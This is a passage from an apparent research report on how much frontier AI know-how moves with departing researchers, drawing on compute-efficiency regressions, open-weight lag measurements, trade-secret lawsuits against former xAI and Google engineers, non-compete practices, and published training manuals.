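His terms for investors suggest that he did not think individuals were easy to replace. GMT Eight's *China’s DeepSeek Imposes Anti-Poaching Condition in First External Fundraise* (2026) reports that investors had to promise not to recruit DeepSeek's employees or encourage them to start competing companies. DeepSeek had caught up without hiring from the leading laboratories, but within a few years competitors were hiring its researchers. Tech Buzz China's *DeepSeek’s Bet That Efficiency Can Compete With Scale* names three who had already left.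 Guo Daya joined ByteDance, reportedly for about $14 million a year, Wang Bingxuan went to Tencent, and Luo Fuli now leads Xiaomi's work on language models.

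## Statistics on compute, efficiency and the gap between developers

DeepSeek was short of both chips and insiders, so we can't tell from its history which shortage held it back more. With data on many models from many developers, we can measure how much results differ between companies that used the same amount of compute. Mertens and colleagues did this with 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025.

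### A regression on 809 models

The study measures performance with MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam. Most of the scores come from a public leaderboard on Hugging Face, a website that hosts open-weight models. Mertens and colleagues collected token counts by hand from developers' papers, then calculated each model's training compute using the rule of six FLOP per parameter per token. Leading companies rarely publish these numbers, so the team used an outsider's estimates for 16 models. The team left out reasoning models because it had no data on the compute they use while answering.

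The regression splits each model's score into several parts:

log-odds of score = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(compute) + period effect + company effect + remainder

The period effect is the same for all developers and captures progress that the whole field shares, such as published methods. The company effect, the "secret sauce" of the study's title, is how much better a company's models do, on average, than their compute and release date predict. The remainder covers differences between models from the same company.

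To measure each factor's contribution, the team added the factors to the regression in every possible order and averaged how much each one improved the fit. Across all models, compute explained 32 per cent of the variation in performance and company effects explained 14 to 18 per cent. Among major developers alone, the company share was as high as 34 per cent in some samples. Shared progress explained much less, partly because all the models came out within two and a half years. Almost half of the variation in the full sample was unexplained.

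The table expresses each company effect as how many times more compute a typical small developer would need to get the same score. Mertens and colleagues give the figures for DeepSeek and Microsoft, and the others follow from their coefficients.

| Developer | Advantage over small developers | Statistically clear? |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 61-fold | Yes |
| Microsoft | 61-fold | Yes |
| 01.AI | 23-fold | Yes |
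| xAI | 13-fold | No |
| OpenAI | 10-fold | No |
| Anthropic | 9-fold | No |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | 7-fold | Yes |
| Google | 6-fold | Yes |
| Meta | 5-fold | Borderline |
| DeepSeek | 2.3-fold | No |

This ranking is a poor guide to who has the know-how to reach the frontier. Nvidia and Microsoft come first because they were very good at making small models, while the estimates for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI rest on a handful of models whose compute is mostly guessed. At the 95 per cent margin, OpenAI's advantage could be from a fifth to more than 500 times.

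DeepSeek's low position is probably a mistake. The study estimates that training DeepSeek's V3 took 10²⁵·⁸ FLOP, almost twenty times the 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP that its 37 billion active parameters imply. The higher figure matches a calculation with all 671 billion parameters, although V3 uses only the active ones for each token. This overcount makes DeepSeek look much less efficient than it was.

### How the result changes at the frontier

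Mertens and colleagues also looked at why the best model's score improved between the first period and the last, from 30.2 per cent for Meta's Llama 2 70B to 84.6 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-4.5. They did the same for the smallest model from a major developer that could score at least 15 per cent, comparing Google's Flan-UL2 with Nvidia's Minitron 4B, which needed about a fiftieth of the compute.

| Contribution to the change in log-odds | Best model | Smallest model scoring 15% |
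|---|---|---|
| Compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Company effect | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Model-specific remainder | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total, after rounding | +2.5 | +0.1 |

For small models, company effects and shared progress together made up for a large cut in compute. At the frontier, compute grew almost 5,000-fold, enough to account for the whole improvement. The share of the best model's performance that the regression attributes to compute rose from 77 to 88 per cent. The study concludes that no company or country is likely to stay ahead without superior access to compute.

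The size of this effect depends heavily on the estimate for GPT-4.5, which is about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. That is eight times Epoch AI's own speculative figure for Grok 4, a later model that xAI trained in one of the world's largest data centres. If GPT-4.5 used a tenth of the compute the study assumes, the contribution of compute falls from 2.9 to about 2.1, which is still most of the total.

Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without the outsider's estimates. DeepSeek V3 then became the best model, and compute was still the largest contributor, at 1.5. But this check uses the inflated compute figure for V3. With 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP and the same slope, compute accounts for only about 0.5 of a rise of 1.8, so better methods and data would explain most of DeepSeek's improvement on Llama 2. Compute probably does drive the frontier for the American leaders, but the study's evidence for this is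 weaker than a reader would conclude from the percentages.

The factors that explain progress over time can differ from those that explain why one company is ahead of another. Every leading developer increased its compute enormously after 2022, so compute can account for most of the progress since then even if know-how decides which of two equally rich companies has the better model. Llama 4 shows that a company with plenty of chips can still do badly.

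### What a company effect contains

The estimated company effect includes the company's data sets, teacher models and software as well as what its staff know, so a tenfold effect doesn't mean that the staff carry a tenfold advantage in their heads. A researcher who resigns leaves those assets behind but may remember how to make them.

Microsoft and Nvidia show how large this part can be. Microsoft trained its small Phi models largely on synthetic text written by other models. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives Phi as an example of how such data can save compute. A Microsoft researcher could explain the recipe to a new employer, but the employer would still need a strong model to write the text. Nvidia made Minitron 4B by cutting down one of its larger models and then training the result to imitate the original. The study's compute figure for Minitron covers only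 this last stage, leaving out the far greater compute used to train the larger model. Some of what looks like secret sauce is therefore compute that Nvidia had used earlier.

So the company effect is best read as an upper limit on how much know-how raises a finished model's score per FLOP. It doesn't capture other know-how. Engineers who keep more chips running increase the number of FLOP, which the regression counts as compute. A team that avoids failed training runs saves money, but the data don't record this because the sample contains only finished models. A method a company discovered late in the period would mostly appear in the remainder.

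Even the part that is real know-how may not move with people who leave. Some of it is team knowledge, which stock analysts and inventors lost when they were separated from colleagues. Efficiency also varies widely within companies, which is another reason for doubt. Among the major developers, a model at the 90th percentile of efficiency needed 41 times less compute than one at the 10th percentile, after allowing for company and release date. On a set of difficult mathematics problems, the gap was 186-fold. Some of these models were specialised for certain tasks, so they are not all failed attempts at the same thing. But if a company with the same staff and data can't reliably repeat its own best result, a few of its former employees will probably find it harder still.

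### Where efficiency gains come from

Gundlach and colleagues showed that the transformer saves more compute in larger runs, and they also calculated how much of the field's progress came from changes whose savings grow with scale. An earlier study had estimated that language models became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, and they could account for a factor of 3,360. Switching from the LSTM to the transformer contributed a factor of 352, and correcting OpenAI's scaling laws contributed a further factor of 3.7. Together, these two changes make up 88 per cent of the 3,360-fold gain on a logarithmic scale.

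Because both changes depend on scale, all the progress of those eleven years might have raised efficiency as little as 20-fold for a developer training with only 10¹⁶ FLOP. Both are also public, so nobody needs to hire a former OpenAI or Google researcher to use them. A departing researcher can still add the smaller improvements, which are worth less than a factor of ten in total, or an unpublished change as important as the transformer, if the laboratory has one.

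The experiments were small, with transformers of at most 29 million parameters, and the result for 2023 depends on extending the LSTM's curve by about five orders of magnitude. Gundlach and colleagues also did not test improvements in data, which Epoch AI thinks may account for most of the recent gains. It argues that GPT-2 and DeepSeek V3 are too similar in design for new algorithms alone to explain such a large difference in efficiency. If data is the main source, a departing researcher takes the recipe but has to rebuild the data set.

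*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts the finding but suggests that gains may depend on scale partly because researchers expected to have more compute every year and chose to develop methods suited to large runs. If so, experienced people who moved to a company with few chips might find methods that work better there, as DeepSeek's staff did when they reduced the memory their models needed. But they would have to invent those methods after they moved.

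### The yearly gain

Estimates of how fast efficiency improves vary widely, partly because they measure different things. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* holds data and model size fixed. *The Price of Progress* (2025) measures the falling price of running open-weight models, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), tracks the smallest training run that has reached each level of capability, which shows how quickly the compute needed to match another developer's earlier results falls.

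| Source | What it measures | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | Training methods, with data and size fixed | 1.6-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Known innovations, 2012 to 2023 | 2.1-fold |
| *The Price of Progress* | Cost of running open-weight models | 3-fold |
| Mertens and colleagues | Shared progress on MMLU-Pro | About 3.5-fold |
| Epoch AI, December 2025 | Compute needed for a given capability | 6-fold |
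| Epoch AI, February 2026 | Best guess, including post-training | 10-fold (2 to 50) |
| MIRI | Matching a level already reached | 60-fold |

The figure for Mertens and colleagues spreads a 7.5-fold gain over the roughly 19 months between the midpoints of their first and last periods. They found no further gain between the second period and the third, so the figure doesn't describe a steady rate. MIRI's estimate depends on subjective weights for the capability levels, and Epoch AI warns that such trend lines are often based on a handful of models.

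Some estimates also ignore differences between developers. One of Epoch AI's earlier models assumed that every laboratory had equally good software at any given time. A critic calculated that dropping this assumption could lower the estimated yearly growth rate by as much as a factor of nine.

Epoch AI's tenfold guess is the most complete of these because it covers post-training, but its 80 per cent range runs from 2 to 50. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, found that the rate of efficiency progress was the largest source of uncertainty in forecasting whether AI research could accelerate itself. Sixfold is a reasonable middle value, but an estimate based on it of how quickly a departing researcher's knowledge goes out of date will probably be far off.

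### Why hiring may not close a tenfold gap

Epoch AI argued in April 2026, with Chinese and open-weight developers in mind, that a company with a tenth of the leaders' compute probably can't make up the difference through better methods. In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu combined.

The argument depends on whether a method helps the follower more than the leader. If both become three times as efficient, a tenfold gap remains tenfold. Followers might invent better methods because a shortage of chips forces them to economise, but this also takes compute for experiments. Leaders can run more experiments and pay staff more. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Transformer language models, scaling laws and reasoning models all came from Google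 or OpenAI.

A follower can also copy, by hiring the leaders' staff, listening to gossip or working backwards from public information. Epoch AI thinks this helps, but not tenfold. Even a company that learned a new method on the day of a rival's release might need three months to train a model with it, while the rival kept improving. Leaders can copy from followers too, especially when the followers publish their work, and researchers move in both directions. Distillation favours the follower more clearly, but probably not by enough to close the gap.

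Epoch AI's best evidence is that two followers, MiniMax and Zhipu, still use much more compute for experiments than for final training runs. If they could learn everything they needed from the leaders, they could skip most of those experiments. But a follower also has to check that a borrowed method works with its own data and chips, and it may be testing its own ideas. The figures also don't show how much more compute the two companies would have used without any copying, or how much a group of experienced recruits would have saved them.

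Part of this argument would change if a leading company closed. Researchers would no longer move in both directions, because hundreds would leave one company at once and none would go back. Followers could gain more than they do from ordinary hiring. But the surviving leaders could also hire these researchers, and would probably offer them more money and more chips.

Epoch AI presents its conclusion as an opinion based on limited evidence and says a breakthrough as large as reasoning models could overturn it.

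### A newcomer with a tenth of the compute

Suppose a leader trains its model with 10²⁷ FLOP, and a newcomer has only 10²⁶ but uses them four times as efficiently. The newcomer's effective compute is 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 40 per cent of the leader's. On the slope that Mertens and colleagues found, if the leader's model scores 80 per cent on a test, the newcomer's would score about 74 per cent. Without its efficiency advantage, it would score 64 per cent. The advantage closes most of the gap in scores, but the newcomer would need to be ten times as efficient as the leader to match it.

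The gap can also be expressed as a delay:

months behind = 12 × log(leader's effective compute ÷ newcomer's) ÷ log(yearly growth in leader's effective compute)

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, training compute for the largest models grows about fivefold a year. With sixfold annual efficiency gains, the leader's effective compute grows 30-fold a year, and the newcomer is about three months behind.

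This example is generous because it makes the newcomer four times as efficient as the company its recruits left. What they remember can at best bring the newcomer up to that company's level. A more realistic newcomer would start with a quarter of the leader's efficiency and match the leader after hiring. The table shows both cases, with a slower rate of progress for comparison.

| Newcomer's efficiency, with a tenth of the compute | Share of leader's effective compute | Months behind at 6-fold efficiency gains | Months behind at 2.1-fold gains |
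|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the leader's | 2.5% | 13 | 19 |
| Equal to the leader's | 10% | 8 | 12 |
| Four times the leader's | 40% | 3 | 5 |

On these assumptions, the recruits would save the newcomer five to seven months, but it would still be eight to twelve months behind. At a company with as much compute as the leader, the same recruits would close the gap. The company histories roughly fit this pattern: Meta got near the frontier within a year of its hiring, while Mistral, with far fewer chips, has not reached it.

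The calculation leaves out the time it takes to hire people and rebuild software. It also assumes that methods are as useful in small runs as in large ones. Epoch AI reports that in an earlier version of the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew from 6.3-fold to 26-fold as compute increased 30-fold. A method that scaled this way would lose about three-fifths of its advantage at a tenth of the compute.

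The delays would be longer if the leaders' training runs were growing more slowly than fivefold a year, and Epoch AI thought in February 2026 that the runs had grown little over the previous year. But according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, total spending on compute is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Some of that spending pays for serving customers. If Anthropic's training compute also grew fourfold a year, a newcomer with a fixed number of chips would lose a fourfold advantage in efficiency within a year.

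### How far behind open-weight models are

The lag between closed models and the best open-weight ones gives a rough check on these numbers, since many open-weight developers have much less compute than the leaders. Raschka (2026) measured this lag in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* by finding when a closed model first reached each open-weight model's score on a general index. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

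Other measurements give longer delays. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 tests and found a bigger gap on tests with private questions. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), covers cybersecurity, as do Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

| Date in 2026 | Source | Type of test | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | Epoch AI | General index | 4 months on average since January |
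| May | *How far behind are open models?* | Public tests | 4–6 months |
| May | *How far behind are open models?* | Private tests | 8–10 months |
| July | AISI | Cybersecurity | 4–7 months |
| October | Mantell and Stewart | Cybersecurity | 6–7 months |
| December | Raschka | General index | 3 months (Kimi K3.1 Pro) |

The October figure is for Zhipu's GLM-5.3, which scored 160 on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had scored 162 in April, and the leaders had reached 171 by October. Some of these scores come from only a few tests.

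All the delays are measured between public releases, and Raschka points out that the leading laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. But the length of a delay also depends on when companies choose to release. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, and the gap then grew by 29 days only because no better open-weight model came out.

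A delay of three to ten months is close to what the worked example gives for a newcomer with a tenth of the leader's compute and one to four times its efficiency. That doesn't prove that open-weight developers are so efficient, because some have more than a tenth of the leaders' compute, and distillation can make a model better than its developer's own methods would. Differences in compute don't fully explain the delay either. Amazon runs some of the world's largest data centres, yet its best open-weight model was about three months further behind than Moonshot's, though Amazon may have put only a small part of its compute into Ergo.

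## What court files and insiders say leavers take

Court records give some evidence of what an individual researcher took to a new employer, which test scores can't show. A company that sues a former employee has to tell the judge what it thinks that person took. Three recent American cases involve frontier AI companies: xAI's suits against its former engineer Xuechen Li and against OpenAI, and the prosecution of former Google employee Linwei Ding.

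### Xuechen Li

Li joined xAI in February 2024 as one of its first twenty or so engineers and helped train its Grok models. xAI's *Complaint* (2025) says his work gave him access to every part of the company's technology. It alleges that on 25 July 2025 he renamed and compressed confidential files, copied them from his work laptop to personal storage, and deleted his browser history and system logs. He had just sold about $7 million of xAI shares. He resigned on 28 July, having already accepted a job at OpenAI.

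xAI says Li admitted the copying in a handwritten document with his lawyer present. It also claims the files could save a competitor billions of dollars and years of engineering, though as the plaintiff it has a strong incentive to give a high estimate. Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025) reports that the accusation covers xAI's "entire code base".

Judge Rita Lin's *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) required Li to hand over his devices and accounts for examination. It also barred him from any generative AI role at a competitor, and from discussing generative AI with a competitor's staff, until xAI confirmed that he no longer had its confidential information. This condition formally covered what he remembered, because his contract counted "know-how"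 as confidential, but xAI could check only devices, accounts and papers. Once xAI had confirmed that he had deleted its information, the ban would no longer have stopped Li from joining a rival with everything he remembered.

OpenAI withdrew its offer. In June 2026 xAI was still suing Li, who denied wrongdoing.

### xAI against OpenAI

In September 2025 xAI sued OpenAI as well, over eight engineers and executives who had left in quick succession. It accused two of them, Li and Jimmy Fraiture, of taking source code. Sarah Tishler, a trade secret lawyer, describes the claims in Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*. The alleged secrets ranged from the methods for training and fine-tuning Grok to the cabling, power and cooling of xAI's data centres. Fraiture allegedly copied code with AirDrop, Apple's wireless file transfer. A finance executive allegedly took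 a data centre expansion plan to OpenAI, where he then managed GPU purchases and new facilities.

OpenAI replied that Li had never worked there and that Fraiture had deleted his copies before he joined. OpenAI's *Motion to Dismiss* argued that xAI had not alleged that OpenAI itself acquired, used or knew about the secrets. Lin agreed in February 2026, but gave xAI a chance to revise its claim. Daily Journal's *xAI's lawsuit against OpenAI dismissed with leave to amend* quotes her as writing that xAI might have a case against "a couple of its former employees".

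The revised suit focused on a presentation Li gave about his work while OpenAI was recruiting him. xAI said that OpenAI had wanted to learn the reinforcement learning and post-training techniques behind Grok 4. Claims Journal's *Judge Dismisses Musk's xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026) reports that Lin dismissed the revised suit on 15 June 2026. She considered it routine to ask candidates about past work, and saw no basis for inferring that OpenAI had pushed Li to reveal anything confidential. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026), xAI may not amend the suit again.

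The presentation was the closest any of these cases came to involving a remembered secret, and xAI could not get the claim to trial. Lin did not have to decide whether Li had revealed any secrets. Candidates for research jobs routinely talk for hours with people who know what to ask, so interviews probably spread some secrets even when nobody changes employer.

### Linwei Ding

Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential information to a personal account between about May 2022 and April 2023. The pages covered Google's AI chips, its GPU systems, a network card, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. While still at Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese company and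 set up another. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) identifies the company he set up as Zhisuan.

In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions in August because prosecutors had not proved that Ding intended or knew that he would benefit the Chinese government. Chhabria let the theft convictions stand, although he wrote that the evidence showed an "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" theft, according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. On 1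 September he sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution, according to Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026).

The State Department imposed sanctions on Ding's business network in October, while his appeal was pending (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*). The sanctions covered five Chinese entities (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*).

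Ding's pages were more about running chips well than about training methods. He had worked at Google for three years before he began copying, and he evidently did not trust his memory for this much engineering detail, though he may instead have wanted something to support his pitch to investors. Prosecutors had to prove that he stole the secrets, but they did not have to prove that anyone could have built the machine from them. The Soviet bomb project had about 10,000 stolen pages and still repeated the calculations and experiments.

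### Why the cases are mostly about files

Companies usually find out about copying from computer records. Uploads, AirDrop transfers and attempts to delete logs all leave traces, but remembering something does not. In its suit against OpenAI, xAI accused only two of the eight people involved of copying code. The other engineers may have known just as much, but xAI had no logs of that to present in court.

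The rules of evidence also make it easier to sue over copied files than over know-how. Tishler explains that a growing number of courts expect a plaintiff to identify the stolen secret with "sufficient particularity", which is much easier for a folder of source code than for a sense of which experiments are worth running. The plaintiff must then show that someone acquired, disclosed or used the secret, which is difficult when even a model's developers can't trace its abilities to particular decisions.

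Courts sometimes treat a company's fast progress as evidence that it used a competitor's confidential information. In a 2019 case about self-driving cars, a former chief executive's new company showed advanced driving abilities ten weeks after another employee had left the old company. An expert testified that nobody could have developed those abilities independently in that time, and the judge found this persuasive enough to grant a preliminary injunction. The same argument would be weaker against an AI company, where fast progress may only mean that the staff have done the work before. Mistral's founders, for example, wrote new training code and released a good model in about four months.

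Lawsuits therefore make stolen documents look more important, relative to memory, than they probably are. But if Li did copy the code, one of xAI's earliest engineers thought having files as well as experience was worth a serious legal risk.

### What the law lets people keep in their heads

American trade secret law protects information that is valuable because it is secret, if the owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. The law covers secrets that a person holds only in memory, but not general skill, even if the person developed that skill at a former employer's expense.

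In model training, trade secrets are hard to separate from general skill. The best learning rate for a particular kind of model can be a trade secret, while the ability to recognise an unstable run is a skill. The law can also protect the results of failed experiments, but this is hard to enforce because nobody can see a researcher decide not to repeat one.

Companies try to widen the protection by contract. xAI's agreement covers any non-public information that a competitor could use to xAI's disadvantage. Such clauses have limits in California. In *Brown v. TGS Management* (2020), an appeal court there refused to enforce confidentiality terms so broad that they kept a man from working in his field.

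California also refuses to enforce almost all non-compete clauses, which forbid people to join a rival for some time after leaving. Some other states let an employer argue "inevitable disclosure", the claim that a former employee in a similar job is bound to use the old employer's secrets. California's courts reject that argument because accepting it would in effect impose a non-compete. Tishler adds that under California law merely possessing a secret is not misappropriation, even if the person seems likely to use it. The federal trade secrets statute likewise bars judges from restricting someone's employment merely because of what the person knows. Lin could restrict Li because xAI had evidence of copying, but a colleague who had copied nothing could have joined OpenAI immediately.

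### Paid waiting periods in Britain

English courts will enforce a non-compete if it is no broader than the employer reasonably needs to protect a legitimate interest. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind was using non-competes to stop some of its British staff from joining competitors for up to a year, while still paying them. Some developers working on Google's Gemini models had six-month non-competes, and researchers who were more senior had longer ones. Google said it used non-competes selectively.

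Nando de Freitas, a former DeepMind research director, publicly urged people not to sign these contracts and said DeepMind staff were writing to him in despair about them. By then he was a vice-president at Microsoft, which was recruiting from DeepMind, so he had both a professional and a personal interest in DeepMind staff being free to move.

The payments suggest that Google thinks a year's delay is worth at least a year's salary. It is unclear whether Google is paying to protect secrets or to deny rivals a skilled researcher, because a non-compete keeps people out of a rival's laboratory whether or not they know any secrets. The arrangement also depends on the employer continuing to pay, so a government that closed a laboratory might have to fund the waiting periods itself. In California, it would first have to change the law.

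### What a year's wait costs

Suppose a laboratory's unpublished methods make it four times as efficient as a typical competitor. Suppose also that efficiency improves threefold a year across the field, which is within the range of measured rates. A researcher resigns, waits, and learns nothing new in the meantime. The value of the remembered methods to the competitor is then:

remaining advantage = advantage on leaving ÷ 3ᵗ

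Here *t* is the wait in years. On the day the researcher resigns, their methods would cut the compute the competitor needs for a given result from 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP to 10²⁵, a saving of three-quarters. A year later, the competitor can get the same result with about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP using its own methods, so the researcher's methods would save it only a quarter. The table also shows results for a smaller and a larger starting advantage.

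| Advantage on leaving | After 6 months | After 12 months | Time until it is gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 1.2-fold | None | 8 months |
| 4-fold | 2.3-fold | 1.3-fold | 15 months |
| 10-fold | 5.8-fold | 3.3-fold | 25 months |

With sixfold annual progress, the fourfold advantage would be gone in about nine months. This formula assumes that the field's progress replaces the old methods, but some of it will come from unrelated improvements that work alongside them, so a secret that nobody else has found can keep its full value for years. Another may become worthless as soon as a competitor publishes it. A year's wait is therefore likely to remove much of the value of a typical collection of secrets, but it may leave the best one intact.

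Judgement probably lasts longer than recipes, because a researcher who can find a good data mixture doesn't need to remember the last one. Experience with misleading small tests also stays useful after the methods have changed. But judgement can get worse too. American weapons designers grew overconfident in their computer codes during a three-year pause in testing, and a researcher kept away from large training runs for a year might become overconfident too. Big changes in method could also make old instincts wrong. Nobody has measured how quickly this happens in AI.

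### Small secrets, tribal knowledge and scarce compute

Insiders disagree about what a leaver's knowledge is worth. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said at the Council on Foreign Relations in March 2025 that the industry had $100 million secrets that were only a few lines of code. If so, one person could leave with several of them memorized. Amodei was warning about Chinese industrial espionage and wanted the US government to help protect companies like Anthropic. He did not explain how he arrived at the figure.

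A researcher quoted in the Wall Street Journal that June instead referred to "tribal knowledge", which the newspaper described as almost impossible to replicate. Law in Action's *Can AI Do That?* reproduces the passage, which is about Meta's attempts to recruit top AI researchers. The researcher was anonymous, and people in that small group had an obvious interest in seeming irreplaceable while Meta was bidding for them. The same passage mentions rival researchers who had shared houses in San Francisco and discussed papers there, so some of this knowledge evidently passes between companies without anyone resigning.

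Others think that researchers have more ideas than they can test. Sholto Douglas, then working on Gemini at Google DeepMind, said on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in 2024 that many researchers had long lists of ideas and that the hard part was choosing among them with poor information. He guessed that ten times as much compute would make the Gemini programme about five times faster. Researchers compete with their colleagues for chips, so most have reason to say their employer should buy more.

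These accounts can be reconciled. If every idea needs expensive tests, a laboratory may spend heavily to find the few that work, and the result may still fit into a few lines. A newcomer who already knows the answer can skip most of the tests. Scarce compute would then make a remembered result more valuable and an untested idea less so. Failed tests would also be worth remembering, since a new employer could avoid repeating them. The new employer would still need enough compute to train the model.

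### How training teams are organised

Nathan Lambert, who helped lead post-training at the non-profit laboratory Ai2, describes what a single leaver can't easily take. His Interconnects article *Managing frontier model training organizations (or teams)* draws on his own work and on private conversations with people at leading companies, which outsiders can't check. He says core modelling teams stay small even as AI companies grow. Pretraining involves only a few big runs a year, and the people who settle the final design and data have to fit everyone's improvements into those runs. A company can easily add staff to collect data or write tests, but it can't usefully add many to the core team.

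Lambert thinks organisations often fail at this point. They can do a lot of good research and still fail to combine it, because managers impose a technical choice that the experiments don't support or insist that every team's contribution goes into the model. He thought Google had taken a long time to get this right and that Meta, despite its talent and resources, still seemed to be looking for the right culture. A recruit can describe how a good laboratory makes such decisions, but can't make a new employer's managers behave that way.

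However, the few people who combine everyone's work are easier to move than a whole company. If they left together, they might take much of the team's knowledge with them. In a footnote, Lambert calls some hoarding of information inevitable because the best employees have so much know-how.

Lambert's own project, Tülu 3, added post-training to Meta's Llama 3.1 models. Its team of more than twenty worked from mid-July to late November 2024, using between 100 and 600 GPUs at a time, and evaluated about 1,000 versions of their own and competitors' models. Lambert estimates that two to four focused engineers could apply the finished approach elsewhere, and that pushing the frontier takes ten times the resources of repeating well-documented work. In his experience, post-training results from small models carry over very well to larger ones, so judgement about scale may matter less in post-training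 than in pretraining.

Lambert still names compute as the main bottleneck, followed by people willing to persist with new data experiments. Ai2 has far fewer chips than the leading companies, so he probably feels the shortage more than most. He also estimates that the project would have taken about a month less if the team had been working on the same problem all year. Restarting took that extra month even though the team still had its people, code and earlier recipes. A group that left a closed company would also have to rebuild the code and recipes.

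## Whether know-how is moving from people into documents and AI agents

How much a group of departing researchers would have to rebuild depends partly on how much of the work standard equipment can now do. This happened with PCR, the method for copying DNA, when a machine took over work that had required an unusually skilled technician. Dennis points out that a laboratory still needs someone with training, but only in using its own machine, and that person doesn't need to have studied under Kary Mullis, who invented the method. Buying equipment helped Iraq's bomb designers much less, because they still had to work out what to build with it.

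Model training is partway through the same change. *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), a free manual from the model-hosting company Hugging Face, compares four software packages that spread a training run over many chips. A new team can also benefit from years of other people's debugging by starting from a published design that already works, as Moonshot did when it based Kimi K2 on DeepSeek's V3.

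### What the logbooks and manuals contain

One early written record is the logbook Meta published in 2022. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) describes how the team trained a 175-billion-parameter model to match OpenAI's GPT-3, then two years old. The run used 992 GPUs and lasted about two months. Hardware failures led to at least 35 manual restarts and, by the team's estimate, more than 70 automatic ones. When the loss shot up, the engineers went back to an earlier saved copy, lowered the learning rate and tried again. They chose which copy to use by watching two internal measurements that tended to go wrong when the loss did. The model roughly matched GPT-3 on ten of 16 tasks.

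Lockwood calculates in *OPT-175B*, a set of notes on the logbook, that the job was running only 52 to 59 per cent of the time. Without stoppages, it would have finished in a little over half the time, so better troubleshooting could have sped up the job by at most a factor of two. Some stoppages came from hardware failures that no expert could have prevented. The logbook lists remedies that worked on one model, but teams working on a different model still have to guess which to try first.

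Hugging Face's manual covers a smaller model, SmolLM3, which has 3 billion parameters and was trained on 11 trillion tokens. The manual includes the team's mistakes, such as having to restart the run after a trillion tokens because a bug in how it split the model across chips had been harming training unnoticed. Some of the advice fits in a single sentence. For instance, scientific papers can make a small model worse because their style is so narrow, even though they look like ideal training data. A team that didn't know this could waste weeks, much as Iran's engineers lost centrifuges because they lacked a simple instruction about gloves.

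People at Hugging Face who had done similar work for years think two or three people with enough compute could now pretrain a model like Meta's Llama 3, which was near the frontier in 2024. Three beginners might not manage it. The manual also acknowledges that it can't teach everything. It says people learn training by doing it, and that a team that trains a model every quarter will improve much faster than one that trains a model every year. It advises testing every change before adopting it, but no team can test everything, and choosing among plausible changes takes judgement. In the lecture *The Secrets to Training World-Class LLMs*, Tunstall, one of the manual's co-authors, adds that most of the decisions that mattered never get into the published paper.

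Other manuals supply results that a small team couldn't have produced itself. The Decoder's *Hugging Face explains how train large AI models in the "Ultra-Scale Playbook"* describes an earlier guide based on more than 4,000 experiments on up to 512 GPUs. By August 2026 Argonne National Laboratory (2026), which runs some of the American government's supercomputers, was teaching a course for people who knew supercomputing but had never trained a large language model. It covered hardware failures and automatic restarts. Four years earlier, Meta's engineers had dealt with many such failures by hand.

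Some developers now publish nearly everything about how they train their models. *Olmo 3* (2025), from Ai2, came with saved copies of the model from every stage of training, the exact data mixtures and 9 trillion tokens of cleaned text for pretraining. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar release, with data mixtures, code and settings for each stage. Such releases can include far more data than a departing researcher could remember. But Instella uses only 2.8 billion parameters at a time, about a fifteenth as many as Thinking Machines' Inkling, and the leading companies publish nothing comparable about their largest runs. The lack of such information may have held back the Swiss team behind Apertus.

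### Epoch AI's test of agents as newcomers

An AI agent trained on public text is a bit like a newcomer who has read the whole literature but has never worked in a laboratory. If such agents can do frontier research, a team may not need people from a leading company.

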